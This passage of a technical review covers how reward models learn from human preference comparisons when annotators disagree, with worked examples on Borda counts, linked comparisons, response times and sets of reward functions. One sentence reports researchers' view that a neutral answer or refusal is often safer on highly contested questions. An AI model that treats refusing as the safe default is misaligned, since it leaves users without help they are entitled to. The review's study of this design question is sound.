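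*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model much closer to categorical DPL. A language model is prompted to rate a response from 1 to 9, and its probabilities for the nine digits are used as the score distribution. The scores of the two responses are again independent, but the loss counts a tie as a wrong prediction, whereas DPL counts it as half right.

This difference can create a wide range without any disagreement. Suppose two responses are nearly identical, so annotators choose between them at random and the model must give them the same distribution. On these comparisons alone, the loss is lowest when the distribution is spread evenly over all nine scores, because this makes ties least likely. DPL's categorical loss would be just as low if both responses always got the same score, but the bonus for spreading probability would again favour an even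 distribution.

The paper argues that its model can represent disagreement between annotators, but its main experiments don't test this. One measures calibration, or how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The average calibration error fell from 26.72% for the untrained language model to 10.62% after training on preferences, and to 5.18% when the training data also included labels rating responses as good, normal or bad. But the test compared the model with a single correct quality label for each response, so a model can do well on this test without representing how opinions divide. Replacing the new loss with the BTL loss reduced accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks.

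*Z-Reward* (2026) interprets such distributions more cautiously. It trains a reward model for images to predict a distribution over score levels, and describes this distribution as the model's own uncertainty, not as an observed distribution of annotators' opinions.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) object in *Diffusion Reward Models* that normal distributions have only one peak, that categories limit precision, and that separately estimated quantiles can come out in the wrong order. Their model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a score, guided by a language model's representation of the response. Repeating this many times produces a sample of scores whose distribution can have any shape.

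The researchers report that the distributions had more peaks when repeated human annotations disagreed more, and that rewards from the model improved RLHF. One version of the model learns from numerical ratings of 19 attributes and another from 273,000 preference pairs. Preference pairs have no numerical scores, so the researchers made up targets for the second version. With the margin they used, the target is +0.5 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one.

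An unrestricted model that learned only to reproduce these targets would score response a at +0.5 with probability BC(a) and at −0.5 otherwise. The mean score would be BC(a) − 0.5 and the variance would be BC(a) × (1 − BC(a)), so the whole distribution would depend only on the Borda count. A response that everyone ranks exactly in the middle would have two equal peaks, although nobody disagrees about it. The actual training adds a BTL loss, so the real distributions will differ, but two peaks in this version's output aren't enough to show that opinions are divided.

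A more flexible reward distribution therefore doesn't supply the information that comparisons lack. Fang and colleagues instead add labels for whether each response's quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. They report better results than other methods on four datasets with diverging preferences, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In these experiments, the labels came from another reward model or from quality ratings by language models or people, combined into one score per response. Such labels can set the reward scale, but one score per response doesn't show how much people's opinions of it differ.

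## What extra data would identify how preferences vary?

One comparison from each annotator shows how many people prefer one response to another. It doesn't show whether the people in the minority on one question are also in the minority on the next, or how much they care. Developers could recover much of this information by changing what they record, such as which answers came from the same person, though how much depends on assumptions about how people choose.

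### Two answers from the same person

Suppose each annotator compares a long, funny response with a short, plain one, and then a long, plain response with a short, funny one. In one population, people care only about length, and half of them prefer long responses. In another, people care only about humour, and half prefer funny responses.

| First choice | Second choice | People who care about length | People who care about humour |
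|---|---|---|---|
| Long, funny | Long, plain | 50% | 0% |
| Long, funny | Short, funny | 0% | 50% |
| Short, plain | Long, plain | 0% | 50% |
| Short, plain | Short, funny | 50% | 0% |

In both populations, each of the four responses wins half its comparisons against each of the others, if ties count as half a win. A BTL fit therefore gives all four the same score, and a distributional reward model can't tell the populations apart either. But if developers know which two answers came from the same person, they can see that everyone in the first population chose the same length twice and nobody in the second did.

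Mistakes weaken this pattern but don't remove it. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 68% of people in the first population choose the same length twice, compared with 32% in the second. If everyone chose at random, 50% would. Linking each person's answers can therefore distinguish lasting disagreement from carelessness, even when the two questions are different.

The two populations also need different products. Offering a long and a short version would satisfy everyone in the first population, while the second needs a funny and a plain version.

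### Identifying the whole distribution

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study what such data can reveal in general. In their model, each annotator gives every feature of a response a weight and picks the response with the higher weighted sum. The squares of an annotator's weights add up to 1. They assume developers can find pairs of responses whose features differ in any direction, such as one response that is slightly longer and much funnier than the other.

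Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to identify the average weights, and with them the average utility of every response. Write q for the features of the first response minus those of the second, scaled to length 1. If developers draw q evenly from all directions, then

the average of (q if the annotator picks the first response, otherwise 0) = c × the average weights

where c is a known number, equal to 1/π when there are two features. This works because the directions that an annotator accepts fill a half-circle centred on that person's own weights. Everything to the left and right of the centre cancels.

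This result is consistent with the proof that anonymous comparisons can't identify average utility, because the model puts everyone's utilities on one scale and has comparisons that reveal trade-offs. Suppose that in a version of the Pell Grant example, the two features are a mention of the grant and the quality of the writing. The 20% of students with low incomes put weights of 1 and 0 on these features, and the other 80% put weights of −0.1 and 0.995. The average weight on the grant is 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12, so mentioning it raises average utility, although 80% of students would rather not read about it. Comparisons that vary both features reveal this, because these students accept a mention of the grant in return for slightly better writing.

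With such evenly spread comparisons, even an ordinary BTL fit of a linear reward would rank responses by average utility. By symmetry, each annotator's answers move the fitted weights equally strongly towards that person's own weights. But this relies on assuming that everybody's weights have the same overall size, so people who care a lot again count no more than people who hardly care.

One comparison per person doesn't identify how widely the weights vary. In the example with length and humour, the average weights are zero in both populations. More generally, if people with opposite weights are equally common, they split evenly on every comparison, so one comparison per person can't identify this part of the distribution.

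Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights. Single answers identify its odd moments, such as the mean and skew, and products of each person's two answers identify the even moments, such as the variances and covariances. A developer could then choose responses by their average utility minus a penalty for inequality, measured by the standard deviation of utility across people.

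Estimating the variances and covariances is practical because the number of people needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Finer details, such as the fourth moment, are much harder to estimate. With ten features, the paper's bound on the number of people needed for the fourth moment is more than a billion times larger with two comparisons per person than with four, ignoring constant factors. These are upper bounds, so a better method might need fewer people.

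A single graded comparison, in which the annotator says whether the first response is better by more than some threshold, can replace the two linked ones. If annotators compare a long, funny response with a short, funny one, half of the people who care about length say that the long one is much better, and nobody who cares only about humour does. Ge and colleagues prove that such answers identify the whole distribution of preferences for almost every threshold, but they give no bound on the number of people needed.

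The proof also assumes that "much better" means the same difference in utility to every annotator. If it doesn't, an annotator who uses strong words freely would seem to have stronger preferences than they do. Still, many datasets already record the strength of preference.

### Choosing the best of three

Asking someone to choose the best of three responses, A, B and C, gives two comparisons from the same person. If they choose C, they have said they prefer it to both A and B, so the developer can link the two comparisons without knowing who they are.

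Suppose annotators choose their favourite of three responses, one long and funny, one long and plain, and one short and funny, and pick at random between responses they like equally. If half the annotators prefer long responses and half prefer short ones, the short response gets 50% of the choices and the two long ones get 25% each. If half instead prefer funny responses and half prefer plain ones, the plain response gets 50% and the two funny ones get 25% each. Every pairwise comparison is a tie in both populations, but the three-way choices distinguish them.

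In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove a general result for a model in which each person's utilities for n responses are one draw from a joint normal distribution. The person picks the response with the highest utility. Unlike distributional preference learning, the model allows these utilities to be correlated.

With three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce exactly the same pairwise win probabilities. Three-way data determine all of them, apart from the overall scale and any amount that a person adds to every response's utility. The proof starts from the shares of people who give each ranking of three responses, which follow from

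share who rank A, B, C = p(B,C) − share who pick B as the best of three

In the running example, B beats C in 90% of judgements and 30% of annotators pick B as the best of the three, so 60% rank the responses A, B, C.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give an efficient method for estimating the model. The number of answers it needs grows with the square of the number of responses, and they prove that no method can avoid this. For 1,000 responses, even a rough estimate takes millions of answers. Their upper bound on the number of answers also contains the factor 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the frequency of the rarest ranking of any three responses. If γ is 10%, the factor is 10²⁴, so the bound is too large to help choose a practical sample size. A language model would need some way to share information between responses, such as features.

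In each experiment, the model used a person's ranking of four items to predict that person's choice between two others. On synthetic data with strong correlations and equal means, the model was right 79% of the time when fitted to three-way choices and 50% of the time when fitted to pairs.

The gains on real data were much smaller. On one set of sushi rankings, the three-way model reached 68%, compared with 66% for a standard model that ignores correlations. On jokes and films, the two were about equal. The correlations mattered more for choosing a set of items. For the best menu of two kinds of sushi, the standard model selected two kinds of tuna, which appeal to the same people. The three-way model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides opinion but suits people who care less for tuna.

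Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis also argue for three-way feedback, in their case for DPO. According to the summary of their argument in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), pooling binary labels from groups with different preferences can make the groups' signals impossible to separate without additional structure.

Two-way choices can also hide indifference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in binary data reflects lasting differences, opinions that a forced choice conceals, or both. Letting annotators answer "about equal" would help separate indifference from disagreement.

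### Repeated answers and average utility

Linked answers don't always reveal which of two responses has the higher average utility. In the earlier example, b is worth 10 more than a to 20% of annotators and 0.51 less to the other 80%, and each person chooses according to their own BTL model. The comparisons split evenly, and would still do so if everyone's preferences were reversed.

Asking everyone the same question twice doesn't distinguish the original population from one with reversed preferences. In both populations, 31% of people choose a twice and 31% choose b twice. Asking a third time would distinguish them. In the original population, 24% choose b all three times and 20% choose a all three times, while in the reversed population these shares are swapped.

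k repeated answers from each person identify the averages across people of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ, where p is a person's own probability of choosing b. The average utility difference is the average of log(p/(1 − p)). No fixed number of the identified averages is enough to determine it for every population. More repetitions narrow the possibilities, but *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that even a platform with many comparisons may have trouble collecting repeated ones from the same user.

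### Correcting the reward with a little annotator information

Shirali and colleagues use two linked answers to make an approximate correction to DPO. Let Δ be the average difference in utility between a and b across user types, and let V be the variance of that difference. Each type follows its own BTL model. To a first approximation, standard training assumes that p(a,b) = σ(Δ), which ignores the effect of disagreement. A better approximation is

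p(a,b) ≈ σ(Δ) + ½ × σ″(Δ) × V

where σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. The variance comes from how often a person would choose a twice:

V ≈ (share who choose a both times − p(a,b)²) / σ′(Δ)²

where σ′ is the slope of the curve. Annotators don't actually have to judge the same pair twice. Developers can train a second model on different pairs that the same person judged, and then ask it to predict two answers about the same pair. The correction therefore depends on how well this model generalises.

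For example, suppose a is worth 2 more than b to half of the annotators, and the other half are indifferent. The average difference is 1, but a wins 69% of comparisons, so the BTL fit gives a gap of only 0.80. With perfect predictions of the two answers, the correction would raise the gap to about 1.01. The correction works well here because people's utility differences are moderate. It can't help in the 20% and 80% example, because two answers per person look the same whichever response has the higher average utility.

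Shirali and colleagues also tested the correction in a simulation with three equally common user types, each with its own favourite among responses arranged in a circle. Uncorrected DPO favoured the responses in the middle, although the two with the highest average utility lay on either side. Corrected DPO favoured those two, and doubling the strength of the correction brought the policy even closer to the best policy. They prove that without information about annotators, V cannot be recovered by any estimator in a broad class that covers most practical training methods.

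### The cost of a fully consistent method

With more information, developers can estimate the average reward exactly in the limit of unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which a member of every user type judges every pair. If the types are equally common and each follows its own BTL model, developers can keep only the pairs on which all types agree, because

log(chance that all choose a / chance that all choose b) = the sum of all types' utility differences

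Suppose three types of people choose a over b with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. All three choose a in 9% of cases and b in 4%. The logarithm of 9/4 is 0.81, and dividing by three gives the correct average difference in reward, 0.27. An ordinary BTL fit to the pooled answers would give 0.13.

In this example, keeping only unanimous answers would mean discarding 87% of the judged pairs and paying for about 23 labels for every pair kept. With ten types, each split evenly, developers would need 5,120 labels per usable pair.

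Shirali and colleagues prove that a large class of methods cannot avoid this waste. If there are more than three user types, a loss that trains the policy directly must ignore every pair on which types disagree in order to reliably find the best policy. The proof assumes that the loss depends on a pair only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give its responses. Developers can avoid the waste by using a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but then they have to train and store several models.

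The method did better than the standard ones when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on simulated preferences from three user types, who liked long, short or medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with standard training, and direct training of the policy improved from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers redrew the simulated answers for each pair until all three types agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the discarded labels. Collecting those extra labels would be the main obstacle with real annotators.

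### Response times

A quick decision often means the person clearly prefers one option. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate average utility from a single anonymous answer per person.

They assume the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. While an annotator thinks, the evidence for a over b moves up and down at random, with an average drift v equal to the difference in utility. The annotator chooses a when the evidence reaches a boundary b₀, and b when it reaches −b₀. Annotators decide faster, on average, when their preference is stronger. If nobody records the time, the choices follow the BTL model, with a probability of σ(2 × b₀ × v) for choosing a.

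In the 20% and 80% example, people with the strong preference decide about five times as fast as the others. Most of the choices for a come from people with weak preferences, while 40% of the choices for b come from people with strong ones, so choices for b take about a third less time on average. If everyone's preferences were reversed, choices for a would be faster. One timed answer per person is therefore enough to distinguish the original population from the reversed one, even though two untimed answers per person are not.

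We can estimate the average utility difference by averaging the answers, counting each as +w(t) if it favours a and −w(t) if it favours b, where the weight w(t) depends on the response time t. Echenique and colleagues derive the only smooth weight function that makes this estimate correct for every mixture of preferences. If b₀ is 1, an undecided annotator takes 1 unit of time on average. An answer after 0.1 units then has a weight of 9, one after 0.5 units about 1, and one after 2 units 0.004.

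Developers don't know the boundary in advance, but they can estimate it from the fastest answers. The whole procedure provably converges to the true average if preferences have a limited range and everyone has the same boundary. The method also extends to rewards that are linear in known features.

The shared boundary is a strong assumption, because it means all annotators are equally cautious. An annotator whose boundary is half as high as everyone else's would decide faster and make more mistakes, and weights based on the others' boundary would overstate a weak preference of that annotator about threefold. Echenique and colleagues discuss possible adjustments for unequal boundaries.

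Response times are also harder to interpret when annotators compare language-model responses. An annotator may spend most of the time reading two long answers, so the total time reflects length and reading speed as well as preference. The researchers describe an adjustment for time spent taking in the options, but their real-world test used choices between sums of money at different dates, which people can read at a glance. In that test, their method did as well as one given the true boundary, while a method that used only choices had a bias that more data didn't remove.

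### What developers would have to record

| Data | What developers record | What they learn, under the model's assumptions | Main cost | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two linked comparisons | Which two answers came from the same person | How preferences for different features go together | Little, if annotators already judge several pairs | Small if each link covers only two answers |
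| Graded comparison | Whether the preference is strong | The distribution of feature weights | A slightly harder question | No identifier needed |
| Best of three | The chosen response and the two others | Correlations between responses' utilities | Reading a third response | No identifier needed |
| Response time | How long each choice took | The average utility difference | Software changes and correction for reading time | No identifier needed |
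| Labels from every user type | Each annotator's type | The average reward across types | Many labels, most of them discarded | Types may reveal sensitive traits |

The easiest changes are to keep the strength of each preference and to link answers from the same person that developers already collect. Linking doesn't require a name or a permanent account number, because a developer could store two answers from one person in the same record without connecting them to that person's other answers. Longer histories are more useful for estimating individual preferences, but they make it easier to recognise someone from a pattern of unusual choices.

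Preference datasets for language models rarely contain what these methods need. Ge and colleagues write that developers typically don't keep annotator identifiers, and Echenique and colleagues say the standard datasets don't include response times. The multiple judgements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 show how divided people are about a pair of responses. To see whether the people who disagree with the majority on one pair also do so on others, researchers also need to know which judgements came from the same annotator.

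The experiments don't show how well these methods work on linked or timed human judgements of language-model responses. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used ratings and rankings of sushi, jokes and films, Echenique and colleagues used choices about money, and Shirali and colleagues simulated the preferences of their user types.

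## Can several reward functions be learned without knowing who judged?

Developers can fit several reward functions to anonymous judgements, and a small set of them can reproduce the win probabilities better than any single ranking. But different sets can fit the same judgements equally well, so the functions in a set need not match real groups of people. Developers still need a rule for turning the set into one answer.

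### Pairwise calibrated sets

A distributional reward model gives each response its own range of scores. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a set of reward functions, each of which scores every response. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses a and b, the functions that score a above b have a total weight of p(a,b).

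Three rewards are enough for the running example:

| Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Only the reward with a weight of 60% puts A above B, and only that reward puts A above C. The rewards with weights of 60% and 30% both put B above C, for a total weight of 90%. These weights exactly match the win probabilities in the data, whereas the single BTL reward was off by 13.6 percentage points on every pair.

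These rewards match the three types of annotator in the example, but a different set would fit the judgements equally well. A set with a weight of 50% on the order A, B, C, 40% on B, C, A and 10% on A, C, B gives the same win probabilities, even though nobody in the population ranks the responses A, C, B and no reward in this set puts C first, as 10% of annotators do. Halpern and colleagues therefore look for any calibrated set and don't try to recover the real mix of preferences. Asking annotators to pick the best of all three responses could distinguish the two sets, because 30% would pick B under the first set and 40% under the second.

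A calibrated set of reward functions also reproduces mistakes. If everyone prefers a to b but chooses b by mistake 30% of the time, reward functions with 30% of the weight will prefer b.

### How many rewards a set needs

Halpern and colleagues measure how far a set is from perfect calibration by

calibration error = the average of (total weight preferring a to b − p(a,b))²

over prompts and over pairs of responses drawn from the starting model. Over the three pairs in the running example, the best single ranking, A, B, C, has an error of 0.11. Putting 60% of the weight on A, B, C and 40% on B, C, A reduces the error to 0.003. The only remaining mistake is on B against C, where the set gives 100% instead of 90%.

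They prove that about 1/(4ε) rewards are enough for an error of at most ε, however many annotators, prompts or responses there are. Suppose a developer could pick k annotators at random and copy their preferences into k equally weighted rewards. For any pair, the share of these rewards that prefer a would average p(a,b), with a variance of p(a,b) × (1 − p(a,b))/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average error over all possible picks is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one pick has an error no larger than that. With 25 rewards, the bound is 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points. Lowering the bound to a typical gap of 1 point takes 2,500 rewards.

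Developers can't use the proof to find the set because they can't see annotators' complete preferences. For one prompt with m responses and known win probabilities, a perfectly calibrated set of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rewards exists. But even in this case, no efficient algorithm can always find such a set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Such an algorithm could also be used to check whether a given table of win probabilities could come from any population with consistent rankings. That check would be enough to solve the NP-hard problem of finding the order of a list of items that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences.

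A calibrated set might contain extreme rewards. Halpern and colleagues measure extremeness by how often a reward disagrees with a random annotator about a random pair. In the running example, the disagreement rate is 30% for the order A, B, C, 43% for B, C, A and 70% for C, B, A. Halpern and colleagues prove that in a well-calibrated set, rewards that disagree far more often than the best possible reward can't have much weight, so developers can remove them without losing much calibration.

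This guarantee is weak unless the calibration error is tiny. With an error of 0.01, to guarantee removing at most 10% of the weight, a developer could count a reward as extreme only if it disagreed more than 120% of the time, which is impossible. Removing extreme rewards can also remove a minority's view. If a developer drops the order C, B, A from the running example and rescales the other weights, the error is still only 0.006, but no reward represents the 10% of annotators who prefer that order.

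### Building a set from real judgements

In practice, Halpern and colleagues add one reward at a time:

1. Fit a reward to the share of annotators who prefer each response, instead of to a majority label.
2. For each pair, subtract the weight that the current set gives to a from the observed share of annotators who prefer a.
3. Train another reward on these differences, so that it concentrates on the pairs where the set is most wrong.
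4. Recompute all the weights, and repeat from step 2.

If the first reward ranks a above b and only 60% of annotators agree, the difference is −40 percentage points, which pushes the next reward towards b.

The researchers built sets of eight rewards from Llama-3-8B on four datasets. MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a collection of Reddit summaries contain human judgements, while PersonalLLM uses scores from models. On held-out prompts, sets of two to four rewards already had a lower calibration error than the lowest possible for a single reward that always favours the higher-scoring response. The improvement levelled off at about six rewards.

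That standard is easy to beat, because a single reward that always picks one side must predict 0% or 100% for every pair. In the running example, the lowest error under this restriction is 0.11, while the fitted BTL reward's predicted percentages have an error of 0.018. The restriction makes more sense for a policy trained with a weak KL penalty, which nearly always gives the response with the higher reward.

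The rewards in each set also ranked new responses differently, though they differed less on the Reddit data. This doesn't show that each reward represents a coherent view, since rewards that ranked responses at random would differ too.

All four datasets have several judgements per pair, but the theory doesn't require them. With n judgements per pair, the measured error is too high by p(a,b) × (1 − p(a,b))/n on average. This excess is the same for every set of reward functions, so with enough pairs the best set still has the lowest measured error, even if n is 1. When n is 1, the model must learn how divided opinion is on each pair from similar pairs.

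### Pareto-Optimal Preference Learning

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, don't try to match percentages. Their method, POPL, looks for rewards that each agree with a different compatible collection of judgements. It starts with a large population of random candidate rewards and chooses among them by a procedure called lexicase selection:

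1. Shuffle the judgements.
2. Take the first judgement and discard every candidate that ranks the two responses the other way.
3. Continue down the list, skipping any judgement that no remaining candidate agrees with.
4. Stop when one candidate remains. If the judgements run out first, choose one of the remaining candidates at random.

The method repeats this with new shuffles until it has filled a new population, adds small random changes to the candidates, and starts again. In the running example, if a shuffled list begins with B over C, B over A and C over A, only the order B, C, A remains, so a later judgement of A over B has no effect.

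A reward is Pareto-optimal on the data if no other candidate gets all the same judgements right and at least one more. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that if annotators make no mistakes, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal. Their formal definition instead requires a judgement that no other candidate gets right, but their proof uses the usual definition given here.

The converse is false. In the running example, some annotators judge each pair one way and some the other. Every possible order of A, B and C therefore agrees with one side on each pair, and no order agrees with everything that another does and more. All six orders are Pareto-optimal, including three that nobody holds. With all six as candidates and unlimited judgements spread evenly over the pairs, lexicase selection would choose them this often:

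| Order | Share of annotators | Share of selections |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | 40% |
| B, C, A | 30% | 22% |
| C, B, A | 10% | 2% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 22% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 10% |
| A, C, B | 0% | 4% |

More than a third of the selected rewards combine judgements from people who disagree with each other. For example, a list that begins with one annotator's choice of B over A and another's choice of A over C always produces the ranking B, A, C. The resulting set isn't pairwise calibrated either, since B beats C in 84% of its rewards instead of 90%.

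Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues first tested POPL on the coin-flip simulation that Siththaranjan and colleagues had used. POPL's set contained a good reward for each outcome of the coin flip, while the set from the baseline, Bayesian reward extrapolation, had a good reward for only one. The baseline samples rewards according to how well they fit the judgements under the BTL model. Training didn't require knowing who judged, but picking out the good rewards did, because the researchers used extra judgements from each group, equal to 2% of the training data.

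They also tested policies trained directly on comparisons. In a grid world, one group wanted the agent to reach its goal through the upper door and the other through the lower door. POPL found policies for both groups, while a baseline that trained many policies by gradient descent found policies for only one group. In simulated robot tasks, one group valued speed and the other safety. POPL tended to find better policies for each group and better compromises between them.

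To test POPL on language, the researchers reused the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data and the tests from the experiment on distributional preference learning (DPL). They applied POPL to the final layer of a standard reward model and combined the scores of 100 reward functions from the last population.

| Reward model | Prefers the unsafe response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
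| Bayesian extrapolation, mean | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| Bayesian extrapolation, 10% quantile | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| POPL, mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, 10% quantile | 15.0% | 65.7% |
| Categorical DPL, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

POPL's mean scored the unsafe response higher in 14 fewer of the 187 pairs than the standard reward did. POPL's low quantile and DPL's differ by only three pairs. Means and quantiles across a set of rewards also depend on each reward's scale, which doesn't affect lexicase selection because it uses only the order of the responses. The researchers subtracted each reward's median score, which aligns the zero points but not the scales.

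### Inferred groups and the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, assumed that annotators belong to a fixed number of groups, and inferred both the groups and a reward for each. They used a form of expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between two steps until the groups stop changing:

- assign each annotator to the reward under which all of that annotator's judgements together are most probable
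- refit each group's reward to its members' judgements with the BTL loss

Developers can learn several reward functions without group labels, but they do need to know which judgements came from the same person. Suppose one group chooses the longer response 80% of the time and the other group chooses it 20% of the time. A single choice of the longer response favours the first group by odds of only 4 to 1. If the same person judges ten pairs and chooses the longer response in eight, the odds are 4,096 to 1.

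*MiCRo* (2025) describes a version that assigns each judgement, instead of each annotator, to a hidden group. The win probability is then a weighted average of several BTL models, with weights that depend on the prompt. Developers must still choose the number of groups, and a good fit doesn't show that the groups are real.

In a test by Chakraborty and colleagues, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators from two groups of equal size, and the algorithm put all of them in the right group after four rounds. Real people are harder to group because their preferences can overlap and they may not form groups at all.

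The researchers then trained a single policy to maximise

the lowest average reward of any group − β × the KL divergence from the starting model

Before each update, the method found the group with the lowest average reward and trained the policy to increase that group's reward. On 50 prompts, with GPT-4 judging by each group's preferences, the policy beat the untrained model 57.5% of the time for one group and 60.0% for the other. A policy trained on a single reward, with equally many annotators from each group, won 56.0% and 52.0% of the time. The larger of the two differences, 8 percentage points, is about four prompts. When one group had ten times as many annotators, the single-reward policy won 55.1% of the time for the larger group and 45.1% for the smaller.

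The objective protects a small group as much as a large one, but a small group provides less data for estimating its reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the original experiments, where the majority likes positive film reviews and the minority likes short ones, and varied the minority's size. The minority had to make up about 20% of annotators before the policy served the two groups about equally well. Estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of judgements, so a group with 5% of the judgements has about 4.4 times the error of a group with the other 95%.

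To remedy this, Mukherjee and colleagues learn a short list of shared traits from everyone's judgements and describe each group by its weights on those traits. With 4,096 features and eight traits, for example, a minority's own data would have to determine only seven free weights instead of 4,096. They report win rates up to 20% higher than with *MaxMin-RLHF* in experiments on sentiment, mathematics and dialogue. To use the method, developers must know or infer each annotator's group. It also helps less if the minority cares about a trait that hardly matters to anyone else, because the majority's judgements then provide little information about it.

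Finding the worst-off group also requires measuring everyone's utility on a common scale, which more data wouldn't provide. With the running example's earlier utilities, always giving C provides everyone with a utility of 2. B provides only 1 to the 10% who rank C first, and A provides 0 to 40% of people. Always giving C is therefore the best policy under the worst-off objective if there is no KL penalty.

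Adding 5 to every utility of the 10% who rank C first changes none of their choices, but they are no longer the worst off, and B becomes the best option under the objective. A BTL reward fitted to one group has the same kind of arbitrary constant, so developers have to fix it by convention, such as giving every group's reward the same average.

### Turning the set into an answer

Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate policy for each reward and describe several ways to use them. A system can draw a policy at random according to the weights, which they recommend for creative work because it keeps answers varied. It can show every policy's answer or combine the answers into one statement, which suits advice and brainstorming. It can also match a policy to a user's stated preference, which requires some information about the user.

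Developers who want one policy for everybody must combine the rewards during training. The worst-off objective is at one end of a family of rules with a parameter p, as *Projection Optimization* (2025) shows. One such family is the power mean,

(the sum over groups of weight × utilityᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is average utility, and as p falls towards −∞ it approaches the utility of the worst-off group. Applied to single responses in the running example, with the groups' real utilities, different rules give different results:

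| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Draw a reward by weight and give its top response | A 60%, B 30%, C 10% |
| Highest average utility, p = 1 | A |
| Highest power mean with p = −1 | B |
| Highest utility for the worst-off group | C |
| Show the top response of each reward | A, B and C |

The rewards are the same in every row, so the answer depends on the rule. Developers who fit a set of reward functions still have to choose a rule, but they can choose it openly instead of getting the Borda count as a side effect of the loss.

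Drawing a reward at random and showing several answers don't need a common scale of utilities, unlike the other rules in the table. But their results can depend on which calibrated set the developer found. With the alternative set of orders for the running example, random draws would give A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. In the earlier example where annotators care about either length or humour, every pair splits evenly, so rewards that disagree about length fit as well as rewards that disagree about humour. A system could therefore offer a long and a short answer to people who wanted a choice between a funny and a plain one.

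Several reward functions also take more compute to train and use. *MPO* (2025) criticises *MaxMin-RLHF* for the compute needed to train several reward models and for the instability caused by balancing competing objectives. Keeping a separate policy for each reward avoids that balancing but requires training and storing more policies. For some highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than an answer that mirrors the population's views.

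## What do reward models gain from information about the annotator or the context?

A context-aware reward model receives information about the annotator or the criterion, so it can give the same response different scores for different people. Under the theorem's conditions, it still ranks responses by Borda count, but each count includes only judgements that the model's inputs don't distinguish. In tests with simulated users, such models could predict conflicting preferences that a single reward can't represent. In a test with 530 real people, tuning to each person added little to tuning on everyone's pooled judgements.

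### Borda count within a known context

Let k be the part of the hidden context that developers now give to the reward model, such as an annotator's income group. The model learns a score r(a,k) for each response in each context. If these scores are unrestricted, the BTL loss splits into a separate sum for each value of k, and the theorem applies to each sum:

r(a,k) > r(b,k) exactly when BC(a|k) > BC(b|k)

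Here BC(a|k) is the Borda count of a among judgements from context k. The two responses in a pair must still be independent draws from the same distribution, but that distribution can differ between contexts.

In the running example, suppose the model learns whether an annotator belongs to the 60% who rank the responses A, B, C or to the other 40%:

| Response | Borda count among the 60% | Borda count among the 40% | Overall |
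|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.567 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.167 | 0.583 | 0.333 |

The overall count is the weighted average of the other two. A policy that follows the separate counts gives A to the first group and B to the second, for an average utility of 7.0, compared with 6 if everyone got A and 2.8 if everyone got B. The 10% of annotators who prefer C still get B, because the model can't distinguish them from the 30% who prefer B. Distinguishing all three types would raise average utility to 7.1.

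In the Pell Grant example, a model that is given each student's income can mention the grant only to those who need it. Average utility is then 2.8, compared with 2 for always mentioning it and 0.8 for never mentioning it. Each student gets the better answer for them, so nobody has to weigh one student's great need against four students' mild preferences.

The benefit depends on how closely the information is related to preferences. If developers supplied each annotator's month of birth, the Borda counts would probably be about the same for every month, and each month would have only a twelfth of the data. If people never make mistakes, even a perfect description of the context doesn't reveal how strong their preferences are.

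### A latent vector from a few comparisons

Developers often don't know which facts about a person matter. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, therefore infer the context from each person's own comparisons. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), represents a person's preferences by a latent vector v, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. The probability that this person prefers a to b is

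σ(r(a,v) − r(b,v))

For language models, the method works as follows:

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding.
2. For each of the person's comparisons, a small network combines the two embeddings and the person's choice into a code.
3. An attention layer merges these codes into a mean and a variance for each number in v.
4. The reward network takes a random draw of v from the resulting normal distribution, together with the embedding of a new response, and outputs a score.

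The first three steps make up the encoder. Poddar and colleagues train the encoder and the reward network together to maximise

the average over annotators of (log-probability of the annotator's choices given v − κ × the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution of v from a standard normal distribution)

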